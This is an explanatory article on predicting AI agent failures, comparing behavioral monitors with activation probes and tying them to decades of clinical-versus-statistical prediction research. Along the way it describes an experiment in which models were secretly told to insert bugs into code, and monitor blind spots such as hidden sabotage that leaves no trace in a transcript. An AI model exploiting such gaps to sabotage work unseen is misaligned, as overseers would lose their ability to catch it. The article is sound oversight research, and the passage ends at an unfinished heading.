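# Why Simple Behavioral Monitors Can Match Internal Signals in Predicting AI Failures

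## Behavioral monitors, internal-access monitors and how they are scored

A failure monitor for a language model is a program that takes in a record of the model's work and returns a risk score, with a higher score meaning the work is more likely to end badly. Developers can act on the score by stopping the model, restarting it or calling in a person. A behavioral monitor uses only what someone outside the model can see, such as the task, the text and the time taken. An internal-access monitor reads the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output. Internal-access monitors have much more information to use, but they often don't clearly outperform behavioral ones. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026), three measures of how long a run had gone on ranked a coding agent's runs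 by risk of failure better than the best predictor built on 2,048 of the model's internal values.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the rest of the process for non-experts. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which a stack of layers then revises in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. When a layer revises a vector, it can use the vectors of earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the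 text, and repeats the process for the next token.

Laguna-XS.2, the model in the coding-agent comparison, has 40 layers with 2,048 values each, so it produces roughly 82,000 internal values for each token, while the user sees only a word or part of one.

But the activations in each pass through the model depend only on the fixed weights and the text so far. An outside observer with the full text lacks only the weights and what the model computes with them, so any advantage of internal access must come from these.

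### Runs and failures

An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This cycle often repeats dozens of times. A coding agent given a bug report will typically search the code, edit a file, run the tests and edit again. A run is one attempt at a task, and its transcript is everything the model read and wrote during the run, including visible reasoning and actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things after the run. For example, an agent may end a run by writing "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Outcomes also vary between runs, so an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time.

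Studies define failure differently. The simplest definition is a wrong answer. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether the solution would be correct. For agents, failure usually means not completing a task. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software issues, counts a run as a success only if the agent's changes make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Failure can also mean harmful output, which a judge has to identify. In Bakker and Louizos's safety experiments, the judge was a second language model that marked each reply safe or unsafe.

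Deception is the hardest to label, because a deceptive transcript may look fine. One way around this is to cause the deception on purpose. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) secretly instructed some copies of a model to slip bugs into code, so they knew from the start which copies were compromised. A monitor that works on staged deception may not work on unprompted deception.

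Labels can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a run in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had planned for, but the test recorded a failure. A monitor that raised no alarm during that run would have received a lower score.

### What each monitor receives

Monitors differ first in what information they can access. The rows below go roughly from least access to most, and all but the last describe behavioral monitors.

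| What the monitor receives | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Task description only | Signs that the task is hard, before the model starts |
| Length and timing | Tokens, turns or seconds so far |
| Full transcript | Errors, repetition, odd commands, visible reasoning |
| Output probabilities | How strongly the model favored the tokens it wrote |
| Answers to follow-up questions | The model's own assessment of its work |
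| Activations | Any pattern in the intermediate values that goes with failure |

Even the top row has some predictive value. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that used only the problem statement and still ranked coding tasks well above chance. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), failed runs were longer than successful ones for every coding agent examined, by 14% to 112%.

Behavioral monitors range in complexity and compute from a word-counting formula to a second large language model that reads the whole transcript. They all work on closed models, whose weights are private. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) gives this as the reason for studying predictors that use only what the agent has produced.

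Output probabilities are a borderline case, but they count as behavioral here when a company provides them to customers along with the text, as some do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) instead classes them as "grey-box" access, together with limited views of activations. Most outside evaluators get neither. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and sees outputs.

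Asking a model follow-up questions is a less crude kind of behavioral monitoring. Sam and colleagues had a model answer a question, then asked it about 50 more, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability the model gave to "yes" each time and used a simple weighted sum of those probabilities, fitted to data, as the predictor. To produce each probability, the model processes the question and its own answer again through all its layers, so the monitor gets some of the benefit of the model's internal computation without access to its activations. On question-answering benchmarks, this method often matched or beat predictors that used hidden states directly. If a provider withholds probabilities, one can ask each question repeatedly and count the yeses, which reduced accuracy only slightly in their test. The models tested were Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini,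 all far behind today's systems, so the exact margins may not carry over.

### How a linear probe works

The standard internal-access monitor is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. Most probes are linear, and training one takes few steps. The researcher first collects runs and labels each one as a failure (1) or a success (0). Next the researcher feeds the text of each run through the model and saves the activations from a chosen layer, often near the middle. A run has thousands of tokens and the probe wants one vector, so something has to give: Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues kept the activation of the last token the agent had written at a given turn, while the linear probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe averages over all tokens. With $x_1, \dots, x_{2048}$ as the values in that vector,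 the probe computes

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{2048} x_{2048} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that failures in the training data score near 1 and successes near 0. The researcher then fixes these values and tests the probe on runs that were not used in training. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the runs by task, so that no task appeared in both the training and test data.

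A length monitor fitted the same way would need three weights instead of 2,048. In either case, the hard part is getting labels. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations, and Google has deployed probes of this family to detect misuse of its Gemini models. A standard probe works only on the model it was fitted to. Bakker and Louizos note that another model may have vectors of a different length, or of the same length but with different coordinates, so the old weights are meaningless there.

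### AUROC, worked by hand

Suppose a monitor has scored five runs.

| Run | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | failed |
| B | 0.7 | succeeded |
| C | 0.6 | failed |
| D | 0.4 | succeeded |
| E | 0.2 | succeeded |

The usual summary of such a table is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Shi and Assunção define it as the share of pairs, each made of one failed run and one successful run, in which the failed run has the higher score. Here, runs A and C failed and runs B, D and E succeeded, which makes six pairs. Run A outscores all three successful runs, and run C outscores D and E but not B, so five of the six pairs are correct and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so a monitor that gives every run the same score gets 0.5, which is chance level. A perfect ranking gets 1.

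Bakker and Louizos's ordinary linear probes scored 0.97 and 0.89 on two sets of safe and unsafe replies, and 0.78 when predicting whether math solutions would be correct.

### False alarms and calibration

AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks cases, but using the monitor to raise alarms requires choosing a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor above flags A, B and C. It catches both failures and raises one false alarm among three successes, so its false-positive rate, the share of successes that it flags, is 33%. At 0.8 it flags only A, so the false-positive rate falls to zero but the monitor misses one of the two failures. AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would be unacceptable in practice.

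This matters most when failures are rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for the related problem of spotting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. Their best probe averaged above 0.95 AUROC on development data. On the test sets, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

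A failure monitor with the probe's figures, watching 10,000 runs of which 100 fail, would catch 43 failures and raise 99 false alarms, so about three in ten alarms would be real. Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 20% would produce 1,980 false alarms against at most 100 real ones. In McKenzie and colleagues' test sets, half of all cases were high-stakes. If half of the runs failed, about 98% of the same monitor's alarms at the original threshold would be real, because failures would be more common.

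Some comparisons therefore fix the false alarm rate and measure how much each monitor catches. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set their monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. That is a large advantage for internal access, but the probe, a small recurrent network with about 350,000 adjustable parameters, had much more training data than most, with over a million labeled passages.

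AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a monitor's scores match observed frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 30% of the runs it scores at 0.3 fail. Dividing all five scores in the table by ten leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because the order doesn't change, but it lowers run A's predicted risk of failure to 9%. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), doubles from 0.17 to 0.34, where lower is better. Calibration matters for weighing the risk of failure against the downside of stopping a run, but the order of the scores is enough for deciding which runs to review first. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so when they sent a probe's doubtful cases to a second monitor, they chose the cases with scores nearest the median rather than nearest 0.5.

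### Two questions to keep apart

An internal signal can predict failure without adding anything to a good behavioral monitor. Suppose a probe and a token counter each have an AUROC of 0.80. If the probe merely detects the length of the run from the activations, combining the two will still give about 0.80. If they miss different failures, the combination might reach 0.88. The probe's own AUROC is the same in both cases, so to find out what it adds, one has to measure the incremental gain, which is the improvement over the best predictor that lacks the signal.

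A signal that performs worse than another can still be useful. McKenzie and colleagues combined their probe with language-model monitors, some of them weaker than the probe, and the combination did better than either alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

Published results on probes versus black-box monitors are mixed, as the review in *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes. Part of the reason may be that the studies tested different things. In two studies that compared the monitors with each other, probes did at least as well as black-box monitors at predicting whether a response would be safe and at detecting models that lie in reply to unsafe requests. In a third study, researchers gave internal tools to an AI agent that audited other models for bad behavior, and the tools did not measurably improve its audits.

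## Simple rules against experts and rich data: the evidence since 1954

Psychologists faced a version of this puzzle long before language models existed. In their case, the rich source of information was a trained person who had interviewed the patient or read the whole file, and the simple alternative was a short formula that a clerk could work out by hand. The formula usually did at least as well. Some of the reasons involve human judgment and don't apply to a probe, so the comparison with AI depends on why the experts did no better.

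### Meehl's comparison

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways a clinic, college or parole board can use a person's file to predict which of a few things will happen. In clinical prediction, someone weighs the file informally. In statistical (or actuarial) prediction, a formula or a table of past cases turns the file into a forecast. The two methods differ only in how they combine the data, not in the kind of data they use. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn" as easily as a test score.

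In the oldest study in the book, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about men on parole from three Illinois prisons, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and counted how many pointed toward success, giving each fact the same weight. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's comparison of this count with two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, slightly better than the count's 76%. When they predicted failure, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could call a case doubtful, which removed an unknown number of cases from their score, while the count covered every man.

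In Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study, five counselors and a clerk predicted the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. The clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and a college aptitude score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. The counselors, four of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers plus other test scores, an eight-page form from the student, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. Among the women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.69 for the counselors and 0.70 for the clerk. Among the men, it was 0.35 for the counselors and 0.45 for the clerk. Meehl's book treated the overall result as a draw. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), Grove and Meehl called the difference among the men significant.

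Meehl counted between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strict one is about which to include. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about equal to the clinical ones or better, and a later correction made the exception a tie. Meehl was fairly cautious about this result. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and often nobody knew how good the clinicians were. Some researchers had also tested an equation on the same cases they had used to fit it, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. But in eight of the fifteen studies with several variables, the researchers had set the weights by judgment or some other crude method, and the formulas still did about as well as the clinicians or better.

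### Later tallies, and what interviews added

*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing clinical judgment with "mechanical" prediction, which means any fixed procedure that gives the same output for the same input. This category is broader than Meehl's statistical prediction. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%. In one version of the count, reported by Grove and Meehl, 64 studies favored the formula, 8 favored the clinician and 64 were ties. A clear win in that count meant a gap about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and Meehl looked for a feature shared by the eight exceptions, such as a field or a type of clinician, and found none.

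So in nearly half of the studies, people did about as well as the formula. Grove and Meehl still thought it fair to prefer the formula in those cases, because formulas are generally cheaper than clinicians. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. The same reasoning wouldn't obviously favor a behavioral monitor over a probe, since probes also take little compute to run.

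A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), found statistical methods 13% more accurate than clinicians in its strictest sample of studies. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that of the 48 comparisons in that sample, 52% favored the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favored the clinician. The record looks less one-sided in medical diagnosis, where published diagnostic rules have rarely beaten doctors in the few head-to-head studies.

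These margins are more surprising than they look because the formula never had more information than the clinicians, and in a majority of the 136 studies it had less. Yet the clinicians' extra information didn't close the gap, and Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found that the gap varied with the amount of information on each side. Clinicians' experience made little or no difference.

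Interviews can still contain useful information. These studies show that people gained little from the extra material, but a formula might have gained more if someone had turned the interviews into numbers. One study in Meehl's book comes close to testing this. Skilled readers of interview records rated each case on several specific factors, and a crude index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the outcome in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted the outcome directly from the same records, they did no better than chance and didn't agree with one another.

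### Where the experts lose

Part of the result follows from the way researchers keep score. Recht's argument starts by grouping together all cases with identical data. Let $q$ be the share of a group in which the event happens. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of $p$ for any member of the group has an average score of

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The best forecast is therefore $p = q$, the group's own rate, for every member. Suppose 30% of a group fail. A rule that always forecasts 0.3 scores 0.21. A person who says 0.1 for half the group and 0.5 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, scores 0.25. The extra 0.04 is error caused by the inconsistency. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric determines which procedure is best. The argument applies when there is a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the data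 and the future resembles the past. Failure monitoring clearly meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third is less certain, since developers keep changing their models and the tasks they give them.

But the argument holds the data fixed. Suppose that some further fact divides the group into halves with failure rates of 10% and 50%. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 then match the rates, and the average score falls to 0.17. When the rates are known, more information can never hurt. Recht's proof therefore gives no reason to prefer three measures of length to 2,048 activation values, and if the activation values predict worse in practice, the proof doesn't explain why.

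In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared people's predictions on five data sets with those of several linear formulas, which multiply each variable by a weight and add up the results. His figures help to separate the effects of inconsistency from those of bad weighting.

One formula was a model of the judge. A researcher fits its weights to the judge's predictions, without using the true outcomes, and then uses the formula in the judge's place. It predicts roughly as the judge would, but without the judge's day-to-day inconsistency. A second formula used random weights. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, drew 10,000 sets of weights per data set, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every variable counted in the sensible direction. A third was a unit-weighted rule, which adds up standardized predictors (rescaled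 to a common spread), each with a weight of +1 or −1 fixed in advance. The last was ordinary regression, with weights fitted to the true outcomes and then tested on cases left out of the fitting. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcomes.

| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
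| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The figures for judges and random weights are averages. Five of the 29 clinical psychologists who classified the patients beat the equal weights, though none beat weights fitted to the outcomes. The 0.19 in the fourth row is less reliable than the rest because usable ratings from the admissions committee existed for only 23 of the 111 students.

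In every row, the model of the judge beat the judge. The improvement is between about a fifth and three-fifths of the gap between the judges and equal weights, and it roughly measures how much accuracy the judges lost through inconsistency. (It's a net figure, because a linear model also discards any good nonlinear insight the judge had.) The rest of the gap comes from the judges' weights. In the three rows about students, random weights did at least as well as the judges' own policy, so the judges' beliefs about the relative importance of test scores and grades weren't helping.

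The judges did know which variables to look at and whether each one raised or lowered the predicted outcome, a skill Dawes credits people with having. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded their features and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression using the coded features did predict survival.

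Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, partly because a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. The exception is the first row, which had 861 patients and 11 variables. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before its fitted weights can be expected to win on new cases. The two grade data sets had nine cases per variable. The faculty ratings had 37, but the fitting used only half of the students, leaving about 18 per variable, which is within Dawes's range of 15 to 20.

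Grove and Meehl's larger collection somewhat conflicts with this, since fitted linear formulas did best there and simple sums of raw scores did less well. The two findings can be reconciled because Dawes standardized the variables before adding them. When a raw exam score of 700 is added to a raw grade average of 3.5, the grade average has almost no effect on the total. More elaborate formulas, in which one variable changes the effect of another, were only about two percentage points more accurate than plain ones once Grove and Meehl excluded one very large study.

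### Machines on both sides

A probe is more like a formula with many variables than a human expert, so the closest parallel is a test of such a formula against one with few variables. The largest such test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of American children, many of them born to unmarried parents. The organizers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and asked the researchers to predict the outcomes for the other half. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine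 learning.

The organizers' benchmark used four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, education and marital status), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries predicted only slightly better than this benchmark. They explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes.

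Several things might explain this, though human inconsistency can't. The extra variables may have mostly repeated information already in the four. There were also about six times as many variables as families to learn from, which would have made real patterns hard to distinguish from chance ones. And much of what happens to a family between a child's ninth and fifteenth birthdays may depend on events that no survey at age nine could record. We can't tell from the Challenge how much each of these contributed, but the organizers noticed that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the team's method.

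In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on defendants from Broward County, Florida. A formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, and so was the pooled judgment of people recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant.

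This comparison is weaker evidence about rich data than it first appears. Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using 137 pieces of information, but its maker, Equivant, replied that the risk score uses only six and that most of the others assess a defendant's needs. If so, the study compared a two-variable formula with a six-variable one. The smaller formula also had an advantage, because Dressel and Farid fitted it to defendants from the same county as those they tested it on.

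In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment's comparison of people and algorithms and found nearly the same tie. But the algorithms predicted better on three other data sets, and also when both people and algorithms received a richer set of risk factors. The algorithms' lead was especially large when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right, and judges don't get that immediate feedback either. These results don't directly test two variables against many, but they show that a short description and instant feedback can hide a difference between two predictors that appears under more realistic conditions. The same could happen when a probe ties with a token counter on an easy benchmark.

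### Broken legs

The classic objection to formulas, raised by Meehl, is that a person can notice a rare, decisive fact that the formula's designers didn't think to include. Suppose a table shows that a certain professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will correctly put the chance near zero, but the table has no column for broken legs.

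Meehl accepted that people can spot exceptions to a formula. But one should count how often a clinician who says "this one is different" turns out to be right. When the forecast is a plain yes or no, overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the expert overrules it. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 cases right, and an expert overrules it 30 times. The expert corrects 12 of its 20 mistakes, but the other 18 changes make correct answers wrong, so the total drops to 74.

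Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that when clinicians are free to depart from a formula, they make more mistaken corrections than good ones. Early evidence comes from a study of 543 college freshmen in Meehl's 1954 book. Counselors who knew the formula's forecast before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the difference was only borderline significant. Using the formula brought the counselors who predicted poorly up to the level of those who predicted well.

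For an AI system, the equivalent of a broken leg would be a rare internal fact that determines how a run will end but leaves no trace in the transcript, such as a plan to sabotage the work. Internal access should be most valuable in these cases, but an average score would barely reflect that value. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail, and two of those failures are hidden sabotage that a behavioral monitor ranks no better than chance. A probe that catches both with certainty and changes nothing else raises AUROC by 0.01, because AUROC averages over all 100 failures and only these two move from 0.5 to 1. A developer might still care more about these two failures than about the other 98 combined.

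But Meehl's reply still applies to the probe. To test a claim that it detects hidden sabotage, researchers should count how many of its alarms are real, and they need known cases of sabotage to do that.

### How much of this applies to probes

Unlike a human expert, a probe is already a mechanical rule that gives the same score every time it receives the same activations. It doesn't get tired or make exceptions because of a vivid story. Formulas beat experts partly because experts are inconsistent, so one can't cite the whole record of those wins as evidence that a behavioral monitor will match a probe.

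In AI monitoring, the closest counterpart to the clinician is a behavioral monitor, a language model that reads the whole transcript and gives an overall verdict. It weighs the evidence informally and may return a different score if run again. The Hodgkin's study suggests it would be better to have the model answer many specific questions about a run and to combine the answers with a formula. Sam and colleagues' follow-up-question method does something similar, except that the model answers questions about its own work.

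Extra variables may also add little when predicting AI failures, but the case for this is weaker than the Fragile Families result suggests. Survey answers from age nine are remote from an eviction six years later. Activations are the computation that produces the model's next words, so a probe that judges an answer the model is about to give is much closer to the outcome than any survey. Using a probe to forecast the end of a long coding run from its first few turns is more like the Challenge teams' task, because much of what will decide the run, such as the output of tests the agent hasn't run, doesn't exist yet.

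The fragility of fitted weights is the finding that applies most directly to probes. At 15 cases per variable, a probe on 2,048 activation values would need more than 30,000 labeled runs. Dawes's rule of thumb was for ordinary regression, and some ways of training a probe need fewer runs, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally. Still, regression did clearly better only on the data set with 861 patients and 11 variables, and the probe with a large lead in Alfano and colleagues' tests was trained on over a million labeled passages, which probably helps explain its lead.

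Probes also have to learn the signs of their weights from labeled failures, a handicap that none of the regressions in Dawes's table had. Equal and random weights worked there because people already knew whether each variable raised or lowered the prediction. The designer of a length monitor knows this too, since longer runs fail more often for many coding agents. But nobody knows in advance whether a high value in the 700th position of an activation vector is a good or bad sign, so a unit-weighted rule can't be used on raw activations.

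## Why the choice of weights matters so little

Random and equal weights did well on Dawes's data sets mostly for a mathematical reason. When higher values of every predictor go with higher values of the outcome, and the predictors tend to rise and fall together, almost any set of positive weights ranks the cases in nearly the same order. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, called this the "flat maximum", a term he took from the decision researchers von Winterfeldt and Edwards. Accuracy is highest with the best weights, but it falls very little when the weights are moderately different.

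### From one predictor to several

The simplest case has one predictor and one outcome, both standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If their correlation is $\beta$, the best forecast is $\beta$ times the predictor. Using another weight $a$ adds $(\beta - a)^2$ to the average squared error, and squaring a small mistake makes it much smaller. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) gives an example in which the best weight is 0.9 and any weight from 0.8 to 1.0 loses at most 1% of the outcome's variance. Dawes gives an example with a larger mistake, in which the correlation is 0.71, the best forecast has an average squared error of 0.50, and getting the weight wrong by 0.3 raises that error only to about 0.59.

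If a monitor ranks runs by a single signal, any positive weight gives the same order and so the same AUROC. With several signals, the order depends on the ratios between the weights, so choosing them carefully matters only to the extent that it ranks runs differently from equal weights.

The correlation between the two sums measures this, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Take $k$ standardized predictors, and suppose that every pair of them correlates at the same value $r$. Let $U$ be their plain sum and $W$ their sum with positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it, so

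$$\text{Var}(U) = k + k(k-1)r = k\,(1+(k-1)r),$$

$$\text{Var}(W) = \sum w^2 + r\left[\left(\sum w\right)^2 - \sum w^2\right] = (1-r)\sum w^2 + r\left(\sum w\right)^2.$$

Each predictor has a covariance of 1 with itself and $r$ with each of the $k-1$ others, which makes its covariance with $U$ equal to $1+(k-1)r$. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

$$\text{Cov}(U,W) = \left(\sum w\right)(1+(k-1)r).$$

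Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

$$\text{corr}(U,W) = \sqrt{\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2 (1+(k-1)r)}{k\left[(1-r)\sum w^2 + r\left(\sum w\right)^2\right]}}.$$

With four predictors and weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weights add up to 10 and their squares to 30. If $r$ is 0.5, the fraction under the root is 250/260 and the correlation is about 0.98. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the fraction is 100/120 and the correlation is still 0.91, even though the largest weight is four times the smallest.

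If 4, 3, 2 and 1 are the best possible weights, these figures also measure how much accuracy using equal weights loses. The equal-weight sum's correlation with the outcome is 0.98 or 0.91 times that of the best sum. If the best sum correlates with the outcome at 0.50, the equal-weight sum correlates at 0.49 or 0.46.

Equal weights are also a good compromise between people who disagree about the weights. In an example from Dawes's 1972 paper, one scheme gives double weight to two of four uncorrelated predictors, and another gives double weight to the other two. The two schemes' weighted sums correlate at 0.80 with each other, but each correlates at 0.95 with the equal-weight sum.

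Adding more predictors makes the weights matter even less if the predictors are positively correlated. As Wainer recounts, S. S. Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough such predictors, almost any combination gives the same prediction.

### Wainer's theorem and its critics

Wainer tried to put a general limit on the loss from equal weights. The theorem covers $k$ uncorrelated, standardized predictors whose best weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving every predictor a weight of 0.5 then loses, on average, $k/48$ of the outcome's variance. Wainer put the loss at less than $k/96$, half the correct figure, because he added up the squared errors across the interval without dividing by its width of 0.5.

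Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, raised a more serious problem. An uncorrelated predictor explains a share of the variance equal to its squared weight. If the weights average 0.5 and vary at all, the average share is more than a quarter, so four such predictors would explain over 100% of the outcome. The theorem therefore holds for three predictors at most. (J. E. Laughlin had already published a correction to it in 1978.)

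Rozeboom's replacement works for any number of predictors. The squared correlation between the weighted and unweighted sums is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1+v^2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

where $v^2$ is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean, and $r$ is now the average correlation between standardized predictors. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 have a $v^2$ of 0.2, and the formula gives the same 0.98 and 0.91 as before. With 20 predictors, much more uneven weights ($v^2 = 0.5$) and an average correlation of only 0.2, the two sums should still correlate at about 0.96.

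This supports a more modest claim than Wainer's. Rozeboom concluded that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort", so rounding weights to small whole numbers rarely does harm, although making them all equal sometimes does.

Wainer also argued, independently of the theorem, that weights fitted to a sample partly fit its noise and outliers, while equal weights can't, because nobody estimates them from the data. Einhorn and Hogarth had pointed to the same advantages in 1975, but they didn't support equal weights when a sample is large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer recommended equal weights even for such samples. Given Rozeboom's criticism, Einhorn and Hogarth's position looks safer.

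### When equal weights fail

The argument for equal weights has two main conditions. The forecaster must know whether each predictor raises or lowers the forecast, and the predictors must be positively correlated once each is scored so that a higher value raises the forecast.

Getting a weight's sign wrong does far more damage than getting its size wrong. With four uncorrelated and equally useful predictors, one wrong sign cuts the correlation between the weighted sum and the best sum to 0.5, and two wrong signs cut it to zero. For 2,048 uncorrelated activation values with signs chosen by coin flips, the correlation would typically be about 0.02, positive or negative. Wainer advised discarding any predictor whose direction is unknown.

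Equal weights also do badly when one predictor should get nearly all the weight. If the best weights for four uncorrelated predictors are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the equally weighted sum correlates at only 0.64 with the best weighted sum, because each of the three weak predictors counts as much as the strong one.

How the predictors group together also matters, as Rozeboom warned. For example, three of six signals might measure the length of a run and the other three something unrelated to length, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and zero between groups. If only the second group predicts failure, the equal-weight sum correlates at 0.71 with the best weighted sum, although the average correlation among all six signals would suggest 0.90. Likewise, if activations contained information about failure that was unrelated to anything visible, the balance between the internal and behavioral signals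 would matter a lot.

A suppressor variable violates the second condition. It may be uncorrelated with the outcome, but it improves a forecast by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor. Suppose the number of tokens in a run correlates at 0.5 with failure, but some runs are long only because the task asks for a lot of output, such as 300 filled-in spreadsheet rows. Suppose also that the amount of output requested correlates at 0.7 with tokens and not at all with failure. The best weights are then 0.98 for tokens and −0.69 for requested output, and the weighted sum correlates at 0.70 with failure. In effect, this sum measures how much longer the run is than the task required.

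Someone checking the variables one at a time would see no reason to subtract requested output and might well discard it. Giving it a weight of −1 raises the correlation from 0.5 for tokens alone to 0.65, while a weight of +1 lowers it to 0.27. So even here, the sign of the weight matters far more than its size.

Because of the flat maximum, someone building a monitor can get most of the accuracy a few sensible signals offer by simply adding them up. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that when systems perform almost equally well, people can choose one that is cheaper to build and easier to use. But the flat maximum can't by itself explain why a probe and a token counter often tie, because they use different signals. It would help explain a tie only if the patterns the probe finds in activations correlate with behavior an outsider can already observe.

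### CURA: a failure alarm with preset signs

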